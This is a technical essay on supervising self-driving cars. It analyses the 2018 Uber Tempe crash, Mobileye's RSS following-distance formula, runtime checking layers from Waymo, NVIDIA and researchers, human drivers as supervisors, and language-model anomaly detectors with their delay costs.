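Volvo's City Safety system can warn the driver of a pedestrian ahead and then brake by itself. It worked when a person drove the test car and switched off whenever Uber's software took over. This reversed the Simplex arrangement, because turning on the untrusted controller disabled a supervisor.

Fortune (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber disabled the factory braking to reduce "erratic behavior". The final report gives two technical reasons instead. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. Engineers would have had to solve both problems before Uber could keep the factory braking as a second supervisor with its own sensors.

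Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Like Uber's logic, the factory system waited about a second before braking, but it started earlier and sounded a warning first. It could also brake harder. The NTSB reports that the car could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road, which reduces *v*/2*a* to about 1.1 seconds.

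Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's stated limits for pedestrians were a speed of 43 mph and a speed reduction of 28 mph. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a test track with the same model of car at the same speed. The car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

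### The operator

Uber's design relied on the operator when its software would not brake hard. Under its procedures, she was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. She started to steer just before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

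The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. But an alert when Uber's software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably have come too late. The operator took about a second to act after looking up, so she would have had about 0.2 seconds to brake. If she had reacted as quickly to Volvo's simulated warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, she would have had 1.5 seconds, just enough for hard braking.

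While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the trip looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and notice its failures less often when those failures are rare. Making a driving system more reliable can therefore make its human supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

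Uber had also removed a safeguard against this. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver, with a simpler tablet, which let the company put more cars on the road. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people in its cars (Fortune, 2019). Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, and although supervisors rarely checked the recordings, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them.

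The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there after taking drugs. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking because he thinks dozens of routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" may be too strong, since this operator was watching a television show, which goes beyond a natural drift of attention. But Uber could have foreseen that some operators would stop watching the road, and its emergency logic had no other way to prevent a crash when that happened.

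### Uber's changes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It had changed all three supervisors and the software they supervised:

| Part | Change |
|---|---|
| Driving software | keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes; treats crossing away from a crosswalk as possible |
| Emergency logic | no longer suppresses braking; brakes to soften a crash; lets braking build up four times as fast |
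| Factory system | stays on, with Uber's radars on another frequency and a rule for conflicting brake commands |
| Operator | has a second person in the car; a camera system sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and notifies a supervisor |

The faster build-up alone makes a large difference. By the same rough calculation, braking under the new limits at 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

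Uber also replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults in this crash, but weak evidence that the software would prevent others, because Uber's engineers already knew what had happened in this one. The NTSB adds that Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash.

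Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² must start about 0.8 seconds before it would reach an obstacle, compared with 1.4 seconds in Tempe, so the software can wait longer for clear evidence. The result does not show that Uber could have removed the suppression at 45 mph without causing needless emergency stops.

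### What one crash can show about coupling

If three supervisors each miss one hazard in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same hazard only once in 1,000. The supervisors in Tempe were far from independent. Uber's emergency logic used the same labels and predicted paths as the driving software, so it failed when they were wrong. Turning on Uber's software disabled the car's factory braking system. The operator had less reason to keep watching as the software completed more trips without trouble.

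An attentive operator would probably have prevented this death, and the factory braking system would have prevented it in most of Volvo's simulations. Removing the one-second suppression would probably not have been enough, because the software recognised the danger too late to stop the car within its braking limits.

One crash is not enough to estimate a miss rate or a false alarm rate. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the suppression may have prevented needless emergency stops on some of those trips. A crash investigation does not count collisions that never happened, so it cannot determine whether the suppression prevented more harm than it caused. It also cannot show how often the two braking systems would have interfered if Uber had left both on.

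The evidence about human supervisors extends beyond the Tempe crash. In comments on proposed rules for automated commercial vehicles, the NTSB draws on six crash investigations, including some of cars whose driver assistance still required a person to watch the road. It concludes that human monitoring is critical and that designers need an effective way to counter complacency.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked the federal road safety agency to require safety reports from companies testing automated cars, and to judge whether their safeguards, including the monitoring of operators, were adequate. It asked Arizona to require a plan for preventing crashes and managing inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before allowing tests. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish setting up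 a formal system for managing safety risks. The recommendations did not prescribe a braking rule or a particular supervisor.

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to the association as closed in 2020 and the one to Uber as closed in 2024. It does not list the recommendations to the federal agency or Arizona as closed. Another developer has acquired Uber's self-driving division since the crash.

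## Onboard checks of a learned driving planner

Uber's emergency logic in Tempe worked from the driving software's own labels and predicted paths, so it could not correct them. Newer driverless cars can have the same weakness. In many of them, a learned planner, a neural network trained on driving data, proposes the car's path for the next few seconds. Nobody can list in advance all the situations in which such a network will propose a dangerous path, so many developers have a supervisor check each path before the car follows it. They disagree about what data the supervisor should use and how simple it must be, and some developers doubt that extra layers make a car safer.

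### Mobileye's safe distance

The best-known rules for such a check come from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

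For the rule about hitting a car from behind, the formula gives a minimum gap:

*d*_min = *v*_r·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v*_r + *a*·*ρ*)²/(2·*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2·*b*_max)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *d*_min | smallest safe gap between the two cars (zero if the formula gives a negative number) | |
| *v*_r | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *v*_f | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
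| *ρ* | response time, before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s or 1 s |
| *a* | hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b*_min | weakest braking of the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| *b*_max | hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula adds up the distance that the rear car covers before and during braking, then subtracts the braking distance of the front car. With a response time of half a second, the gap is

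10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres,

and with a response time of one second it is

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The slower response adds 16 metres to the gap the car must keep. The car covers ten of those metres in the extra half-second, and most of the rest comes from braking from a higher speed, because the formula assumes the planner may be accelerating when the car ahead brakes. Auto GCAS needs extra height for the same reason if the pilot might push the nose down between two checks. A slower driving supervisor therefore has to keep the car further back, and in dense traffic other drivers will move into the gap.

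When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions starts from a safe gap. At the moment the gap stops being safe, it is still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The car therefore reaches either a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument applies from there. Simplex's recoverable set relies on the same reasoning, and here the backup is braking.

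The check also takes little computation, because the car can work out its response to each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest limit, without simulating how all the cars might react to one another. RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape a neighbour that swerves into it.

### Choosing the parameters

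The promise depends on the assumed response time and braking rates, and modest changes in them have large effects. These gaps are for the same two cars at 20 m/s and a response time of half a second:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| as above | 40.4 m |
| front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| rear car can manage only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| rear car can manage 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |

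A car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that better tyres or brakes can let the front car brake harder than any assumed limit. The rear car can also brake less hard than expected because of worn tyres, hot or wet brakes, a downhill slope, or a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip. If a developer chose every parameter for an icy hill, the car would keep such a long gap on dry roads that few people would want to use it. The study was part of a joint project to test and improve RSS, and one of the three worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye.

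Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give a gap too short to prevent a crash, because it compares only where the two cars would stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is behind one travelling at 20 m/s, and both brake at the same instant, the rear car at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The rear car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so the formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 metres. But the rear car is faster for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 12.5 metres in that time, so it hits the front car while both are still moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. A developer who used each car's real braking ability would need the longer formula that Koopman and colleagues derive.

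The proposed remedy for the wider problem is to divide driving conditions into narrow classes, such as a flat dry road or an icy slope, and to prove the car safe within each class under its own parameters. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right class. This approach allows shorter gaps in good conditions, but it adds another possible error in the perception software.

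Mobileye replies that regulators should choose the parameters. A supervisor that assumed the car in front could stop instantly would always leave enough room to brake, but it would also block traffic. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where the safest speed is far slower than anyone drives, and argues that society already accepts a "reasonable risk" there, as it does when it sets a speed limit. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) adds that a developer should state openly which risks it treats as reasonable, and that the whole system should fail no more often than human drivers do. Letting regulators decide is sensible, but the engineering tradeoff remains, because every parameter that shortens the following distance reduces false alarms by allowing some crashes.

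*The Safety Shell* (2023), a simulated comparison of several supervisors, found false alarms. It reports that the RSS design had to brake at 8 m/s², and that it could not keep the car in service in tests where an object stayed in front. A rival design with a third, more limited driving channel usually managed with gentler braking. The paper promotes that rival design, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

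Some critics suspected that Mobileye designed RSS to protect manufacturers from liability. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) replied that RSS forbids a car to hit a vehicle that has run a red light, even if the car has right of way, and lets it cross a solid line to escape a collision. He added that Mobileye had compared RSS with 37 types of crash, which cover 99.4% of six million American crashes, and had found no case where RSS assigned blame differently from common sense. That comparison tests how RSS defines blame, so it cannot show how RSS performs in a car whose sensors are wrong.

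### When the measurements are wrong

Suppose the front car in the example is travelling at 18 m/s, but the perception software reports 20. The supervisor will accept a gap of 40.4 metres when the safe gap is 45.1. If the software misses the front car, the supervisor has no gap to check. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the mathematics of RSS, says neural networks are a big source of such errors. It suggests using the networks' confidence scores, or looking for contradictions between different kinds of sensor. An RSS check would probably not have helped much in Tempe if it had relied on Uber's perception software, which repeatedly reported Herzberg as a new object with no sideways movement.

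Mobileye answers that perception is a separate problem and an easier one to measure. Two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, though they may disagree about whether a car should have yielded, so engineers can count the software's perception mistakes against recorded data. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) counts only the sensing failures that stop a car from following RSS. This excludes many harmless errors, such as a mistake about a distant parked vehicle that doesn't affect how the car should drive, but still includes failing to detect a pedestrian in the road.

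Mobileye's main protection against that error is redundancy. Its paper *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a plan for two completely separate self-driving systems, one that perceives the road with cameras alone and another that uses lidar and radar. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss an object is the product of their separate miss rates. This also greatly reduces the testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality in a billion hours, and verifying that directly would take about a billion hours of driving. They expect to need about 100,000 hours of recorded data if they test the subsystems separately and multiply their failure rates.

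The saving depends on the two systems making their errors independently. If the cameras and the lidar and radar system each miss one object in 10,000, and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same object once in 100 million. But if the lidar and radar system also misses 1% of the objects that the cameras miss, perhaps because heavy fog or an unusual shape is hard for both, both miss one object in a million, which is a hundred times worse. Tests of each system alone would give the same results in both cases.

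Developers also need a way to decide what the car should do when redundant systems disagree. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard, Mobileye uses a majority vote of three sensors. If each is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. A vote does not work for paths, because three systems can propose three different ones. Mobileye instead has one system (the Primary) propose a path, another (the Guardian) judge it, and a third (the Fallback) supply a replacement if the Guardian rejects it. Here, too, the car follows a bad path only if at least two of the three systems are wrong.

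BMW's Personal Pilot L3 can drive without the driver watching the road in some conditions. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), its software calculates a separate set of safety constraints from each sensor channel, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if its current state violates two or more of these sets. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot trigger an emergency stop, and missing an obstacle on one sensor does not prevent the stop if the other two detect it.

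### A checking layer measured on its own

Researchers can find out what a supervisor contributes by running the same planner with and without it. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *SafetyNet* at Level 5, then the self-driving division of a Toyota company. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco and placed a layer of hand-written rules after it. The rules reject a path that the car cannot physically follow, that breaks a traffic law, or that comes too close to another road user's predicted position. The software then generates several simple alternatives, such as keeping a constant speed or stopping, and uses the acceptable one closest to the planner's path.

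In simulation on 80 hours of other recordings, the results per 1,000 miles were:

| Event | Planner alone | With the rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The rule layer removed 95% of the collisions, whereas enlarging the training set reduced them only slowly. The layer also made the ride smoother, but the car progressed more slowly and fell behind 29.5% more often.

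However, the test could not include the most worrying kind of failure, in which the car's perception software misses something on the road. The recordings contain only what that software detected, and the planner and the rule layer both read its output. If the software missed a cyclist, the cyclist was absent from the simulation too. The 95% therefore measures how well the rules catch bad decisions about objects the car has seen. The layer also used the company's own predictions of how other road users would move, which can be wrong for both the planner and the rules. Vitelli and colleagues drove the full system in San Francisco, but they tested the effect of removing the layer only in simulation. The planner was also weak by current standards, and a better one would leave the rules fewer collisions to prevent.

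### Making the planner supply evidence

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) argues that a conventional driving supervisor cannot meet three requirements at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when there is danger, and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. Intervening at the right times requires good perception, which requires software that nobody can verify. RSS as developers usually apply it has this problem because it depends on the car's full perception system.

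Snow is one example of the difficulty, because snowflakes reflect a lidar's light. A simple monitor that braked whenever 10% of the readings came from something close would stop for snow, and it might still miss a motorcycle that filled less than 10% of the view. Software that recognises snowflakes would solve this, but it is too complicated for a small, verified monitor.

In their design, the planner does the difficult work and must prove the result. With each action, the main software must give the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of lidar readings, and sometimes an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose which to include but cannot invent any. Each reading shows that the light travelled to that point without hitting anything, so enough readings spread across the lane show that it is clear.

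The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points reach both edges of the lane and its full height, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small. Any obstacle wider and taller than the largest permitted gaps would have blocked at least one reading. The main software can leave out reflections from snow because the remaining points will usually still be dense enough. If it leaves out reflections from a real obstacle, it creates a hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

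Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted the certificates when the lane was clear behind the confetti. When the researchers made the main software filter out the cables, the monitor rejected the resulting certificate and blocked the action. The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificates had 2,162, including libraries. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

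The guarantee has limits. Lidar rows spread out with distance. Rows two degrees apart are about 35 centimetres apart at 10 metres but 1.4 metres apart at 40 metres, where the checks could miss a crouching child between them. They can also miss a tall, very thin object, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The certificate covers only the lane ahead, so it would not have covered Herzberg while she was crossing the next lane. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules for crossing traffic, but the monitor would then also need evidence of speed and direction.

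This coupling is unusual because the monitor depends on the planner for its evidence but does not inherit the planner's mistakes. The monitor treats missing evidence as danger, which causes extra false alarms. A bug that prevents the planner from producing a good certificate stops the car even when the road is clear, which is itself risky on a motorway.

### Waymo's validation layer and Critic

Waymo has chosen a much more complicated supervisor. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes Waymo's onboard validation layer as a separate, "AI-based" system that checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. According to the company, the layer draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI, and it acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. A partly learned supervisor may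 be able to handle rules that depend on context, such as when a car is allowed to cross a line to pass a stopped van. But engineers can trust Auto GCAS and the 32-line monitor because they can verify them, and nobody can verify a large learned system in that way. Waymo has to establish the layer's reliability by testing, as it does for the Driver.

Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but the layer may depend on the same foundation model that generates the paths. That model also lists objects and road features, which Waymo says it does partly to allow safety validation while driving. If the layer relies on that list, it can reject a path that runs through a listed pedestrian, but not one that runs through a pedestrian the model missed. Waymo could reduce this risk by giving the layer its own access to lidar and radar, since a reflection shows that something is there even if no network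 has recognised it. Neither of Waymo's two accounts makes clear whether the layer has that access.

Waymo also does not report how many paths the layer rejects, what share of those were safe, or what share of dangerous paths it accepts, so an outsider cannot judge the layer. Nor does it explain how the car finds a replacement path or how long a check takes. Waymo claims more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but that record reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads. An excellent planner could produce the same record even if the layer were useless. Waymo could measure the layer's contribution by simulating what would have happened if the car had followed each rejected path.

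The Critic reviews driving after the event, searching logs from the road and from simulation for faults ranging from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Engineers use what it finds to generate better alternatives and retrain the Driver, and the Critic then checks in simulation that each fault has gone. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". However, the Critic, the Driver and the simulator all come from the same foundation model. If that model does not recognise a certain kind of hazard, the Critic may miss the Driver's mistake in the logs and again when it checks the retrained Driver.

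An offline critic is partly protected against this because it does not have to run in real time, so it can use a larger model and look at what happened next. A pedestrian whom the software missed at 60 metres may be obvious in the log at 10 metres. Waymo also uses human experts and reports from riders and local communities, and these people are less likely to miss the same faults as the model. Waymo does not publish how often the Critic overlooks a fault that people find, so it is unknown how much these measures help.

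### NVIDIA's two planners

NVIDIA, which sells computers and driving software to carmakers, adds a second planner. A diagram of its Halos safety system (NVIDIA, 2025) shows an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path, beside a conventional set of modules for perception, prediction and planning. Both receive the sensor data. Safety guardrails then send the car's controls either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. The design also includes signs of anomalies and uncertainty. NVIDIA's later *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing of the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks".

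This resembles Simplex, but the conventional modules are not a simple certified backup like the F-16's roll and pull. They have to interpret the whole scene, and modern perception modules are usually neural networks as well. Because they analyse the road separately, they may still detect a stopped lorry that the end-to-end model misses. Both can fail together if a sensor is dirty or blinded, or if their training data lacks the same rare objects.

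The guardrails also need a better test than whether the end-to-end model and the conventional planner disagree. One may pass a parked van on the left while the other waits behind it, and both can be right. If the guardrails rejected every plan that differed from the conventional one, the end-to-end model could not make the car drive any better than its conventional software does. NVIDIA lists more than 22,000 platform safety monitors and two million integration tests a day, but these totals do not measure how often the guardrails miss a dangerous plan or reject a good one.

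### The case for a single network

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla and two start-ups, Wayve and Waabi, are betting on end-to-end models. Supporters of these models object to splitting the driving task into separate modules. A conventional system reduces camera images to a list of objects with positions and speeds, and the planner never receives the rest of the information. A single network can learn what matters, such as the way a pedestrian is looking. It also needs no "glue code", the hand-written software that connects modules and can contain bugs. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), who work for a competitor, summarise this case as "photons to control" in *Autonomous decisions* before arguing against it. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) are more sympathetic in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, arguing that engineers can spend years writing rules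 for rare situations and never finish, while a large model trained on enough driving learns responses that nobody programmed.

The same objections apply to a supervisor that works from a list of objects. It may reject a good path because its view is poorer than the planner's, as when the lidar monitor treats a paper bag as a rock. It can also introduce new faults. Uber's rule that suppressed braking for one second was added for safety, and Vitelli and colleagues' rule layer made the car fall behind more often.

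Mobileye replies that a single network has these problems too. The car's computer limits the network's size, so the network also loses information. Bugs occur in the software that prepares the training data instead of in the driving software. For example, many people roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove recordings of this before a network could learn to stop properly.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's strongest argument concerns how long it takes to fix rare failures. If 1,000 kinds of rare situation make the network fail, and each occurs once in a billion hours, the car fails once in a million hours. To make it ten times safer, the developer has to find and fix 900 of them. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day will meet about one a day, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that the job would take around three years. That is too optimistic on their own assumptions. As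 the developer fixes cases, the fleet meets new ones less often, so finding 900 would take about 2,300 days, or more than six years.

A supervisor that caught nine in ten of those failures would immediately give the same tenfold improvement. But the failures happen in situations that are rare by definition, and a supervisor trained on the same fleet's data would have had as few examples of them as the planner. Rules based on physics, such as keeping a stopping distance from any solid object, have an advantage because they apply even to objects absent from the training data.

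Waymo's experience is evidence against using a network with no supervisor, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its "safety bar" at its scale of operation. He gave no figures. Waymo still trains its foundation model end to end, but the model outputs a list of objects as well as a path. A developer can therefore keep most of the benefits of end-to-end learning and still have outputs that a supervisor can check. Certified Control would be harder to combine with a single network, because the network cannot provide evidence that its path is safe. Separate software could collect lidar evidence for the path instead, but Tesla's robotaxis and its Full Self-Driving software rely on cameras, which do not directly measure whether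 a lane is empty.

### The driver as Tesla's supervisor

The driver supervises the system that Tesla sells to the public. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network that runs from the cameras to the controls. The driver chooses a destination, and the car steers, accelerates, brakes and handles junctions for the whole trip. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over instantly, and remains responsible for the car. When Tesla began a robotaxi trial in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety driver in the passenger seat and had remote operators watch the cars.

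A driver has some of the independence that software supervisors lack. Drivers don't learn to see and judge the road from the network's training data, so one who is paying attention will often recognise a hazard that the network has never seen. The driver also has full authority over the controls. But the driver has to wait to see what the car does, which uses up much of the time available to respond, whereas an onboard check can be run on the planned path before the car follows it.

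Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry that the network has missed. If the car normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it should start braking 3.3 seconds before it would reach the lorry at its present speed. Until then, an attentive driver has no sign that anything is wrong. Hard braking at 8 m/s² must start 1.25 seconds before, so the driver has about two seconds to notice that the car is not slowing and brake. If the car normally brakes later and harder, at 5 m/s², the driver has only 0.75 seconds. A cautious driver who brakes sooner will often interrupt a car that was about to brake by itself. A smoother, more predictable car is easier to supervise, but its reliability also makes it harder for the driver to keep watching, as the NTSB warned after the Tempe crash.

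The driver's corrections can also help train the network. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers collect the moments when a driver takes over and use them as examples of what to fix. These records contain only the errors the driver caught or thought they saw. If the driver misses an error and it causes no harm, it goes unrecorded unless other software finds it.

For the same reason, takeovers are a poor measure of safety. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite a public tracker that recorded about 300 miles, or roughly ten hours of driving, between critical interventions for version 12.3.6 of Tesla's software. They compare this with Mobileye's target of ten million hours. Tesla has since released versions 13 and 14, but even for the older version, the figure depends on both the network's error rate and the driver's alertness. A distracted driver takes over less often, which makes the same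 network appear safer.

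## Language-model supervisors in driving: their delay, and whether reasoning changes the action

Like an attentive driver, a large language model can sometimes recognise a hazard that was absent from a driving network's training data, because it has learned from text and images about much more than driving. Suppose a lorry ahead is carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car's perception software may correctly detect them as traffic lights and still mislead the planner, and a rule about stopping distance does not help. A language model given a description of the scene can work out that lights on the back of a lorry do not control traffic.

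A language-model supervisor may need several seconds to answer, while the car keeps moving. Some developers also build a language model into the driving model, which then writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. A supervisor could read that reasoning, but this helps only if the car does what the text describes.

### A fast detector and a slow judge

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) divide the supervisor into two parts. A fast detector compares each scene with the robot's past experience. If the scene looks unusual, the detector calls a large language model to judge whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use.

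The detector works mainly on text. Software lists the objects that the camera sees, and a small language model converts the list into an embedding, a row of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Before deployment, engineers compute the embeddings *e*_1, …, *e*_N of ordinary scenes. While the robot is running, the detector computes the embedding *e* of the current scene and gives it the score

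*s* = −max_i cos(*e*, *e*_i),

where the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is −1 if the detector finds an exact match in its memory, and it rises as the nearest remembered scene becomes less similar. Most of the reported experiments use the five nearest scenes instead of one.

To set the threshold, the engineers score each ordinary scene against all the others and take the 95th percentile, so about 5% of ordinary scenes will cause a false alarm. At ten checks a second, that would be one every two seconds if the checks were independent. Consecutive images are similar, so the alarms would cluster, but they would still be far too frequent for emergency braking. The language model is meant to dismiss the harmless ones, as the slower stage of Anthropic's classifier does for Claude Code.

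### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

A robot in motion has to do something while the language model decides. At every step, Sinha and colleagues' planner calculates a normal plan and a recovery plan for each fallback, such as landing a drone in a field or in a car park. Write *u*_i(*k*) for the command that plan *i* gives *k* steps from now, with plan 0 as the normal plan. Let *K* be the longest time, in steps, that the language model may take, and let *T* be the length of the plans, which must be greater than *K*. The planner imposes three conditions:

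| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*_i(*T* + 1) is in *R*_i | each recovery plan ends in its own safe region, where the robot can remain indefinitely |
| *u*_i(0) = *u*_0(0) | the next command of the normal plan is also the next command of every recovery plan |
| *u*_i(*k*) = *u*_j(*k*) for every *k* up to *K* | all recovery plans are identical until the answer is due |

Because the plans share their next command, the robot can follow its normal plan for one more step without losing its fallbacks. If the detector then raises an alarm, the robot can wait safely, because the recovery plans do not diverge until the language model has answered. Simplex keeps the machine in states from which one backup can recover it, whereas this planner keeps several backups available while the supervisor chooses between them.

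In terms of the time budget, the planner treats the decision time *c* as known in advance and makes the robot slow down early enough to afford it. For a car, the cost of a slow answer can be large. Suppose a car must be able to stop within 60 metres, brakes at 8 m/s², and holds its speed *v* until the answer arrives. It needs *vc* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ 60, which limits its speed as follows:

| Time to an answer | Highest speed |
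|---|---|
| 0.05 s, about the time the fast detector takes | 110 km/h |
| 1.5 s, the longest delay assumed in Sinha and colleagues' simulation | 76 km/h |
| 3.1 s, their measured average for GPT-3.5 | 54 km/h |
| 18.9 s, their measured average for GPT-4 | 11 km/h |

A car that brakes gently during the wait can start from a higher speed. The simulated drone likewise slowed and descended while it waited.

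Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can satisfy the conditions at the start, the robot will stay within its limits and always have at least one fallback available. If the language model chooses a fallback, the robot will reach it within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes the robot moves as predicted and the language model answers within *K* steps, but it does not cover wrong answers. Because it guarantees only one fallback at any time, the language model may sometimes have no alternatives to choose from.

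Sinha and colleagues leave the question of what happens if the answer is late to future work. The system could begin a default fallback chosen in advance when time runs out, much as Black-Box Simplex continues with its stored plan when a check takes too long.

### Tests on drones and simulated roads

The researchers compared three planners in 500 simulated drone deliveries:

| Planner | Drone reached the fallback that the language model chose |
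|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after the language model's answer | 15% |
| Plans fallbacks in advance but ignores the delay | 23% |
| Keeps fallbacks reachable throughout the delay | 100% |

The comparison shows that planning fallbacks in advance achieves little unless the planner also allows for the delay. The 100% is less impressive because the simulation made the proof's assumption true. It assumed that answers would arrive within 1.5 seconds, a figure from another study, and planned four seconds ahead. GPT-4's measured delay averaged 18.9 seconds, far longer than the plan. GPT-3.5's averaged 3.1 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.85, so if its delays were normally distributed, about one answer in seven would take longer than four seconds.

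The team also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the box, the supervisor diverted the landing drone to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it sent the drone to a holding area. A keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and GPT-3.5 correctly judged the keyboard harmless. These flights show that the parts work together on real hardware, but were too few to estimate an error rate.

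For the slow judge, the researchers measured error rates on written descriptions of unusual scenes facing an air taxi, some dangerous and some harmless:

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies missed | Harmless anomalies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, immediate answer | 3% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 11% | 10% |

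Reasoning before answering raised overall accuracy for both models, from 79% to 90% for GPT-4, but it also caused most of the delay. These models are now old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current ones. The tradeoff between accuracy and delay remains as long as longer reasoning takes more time.

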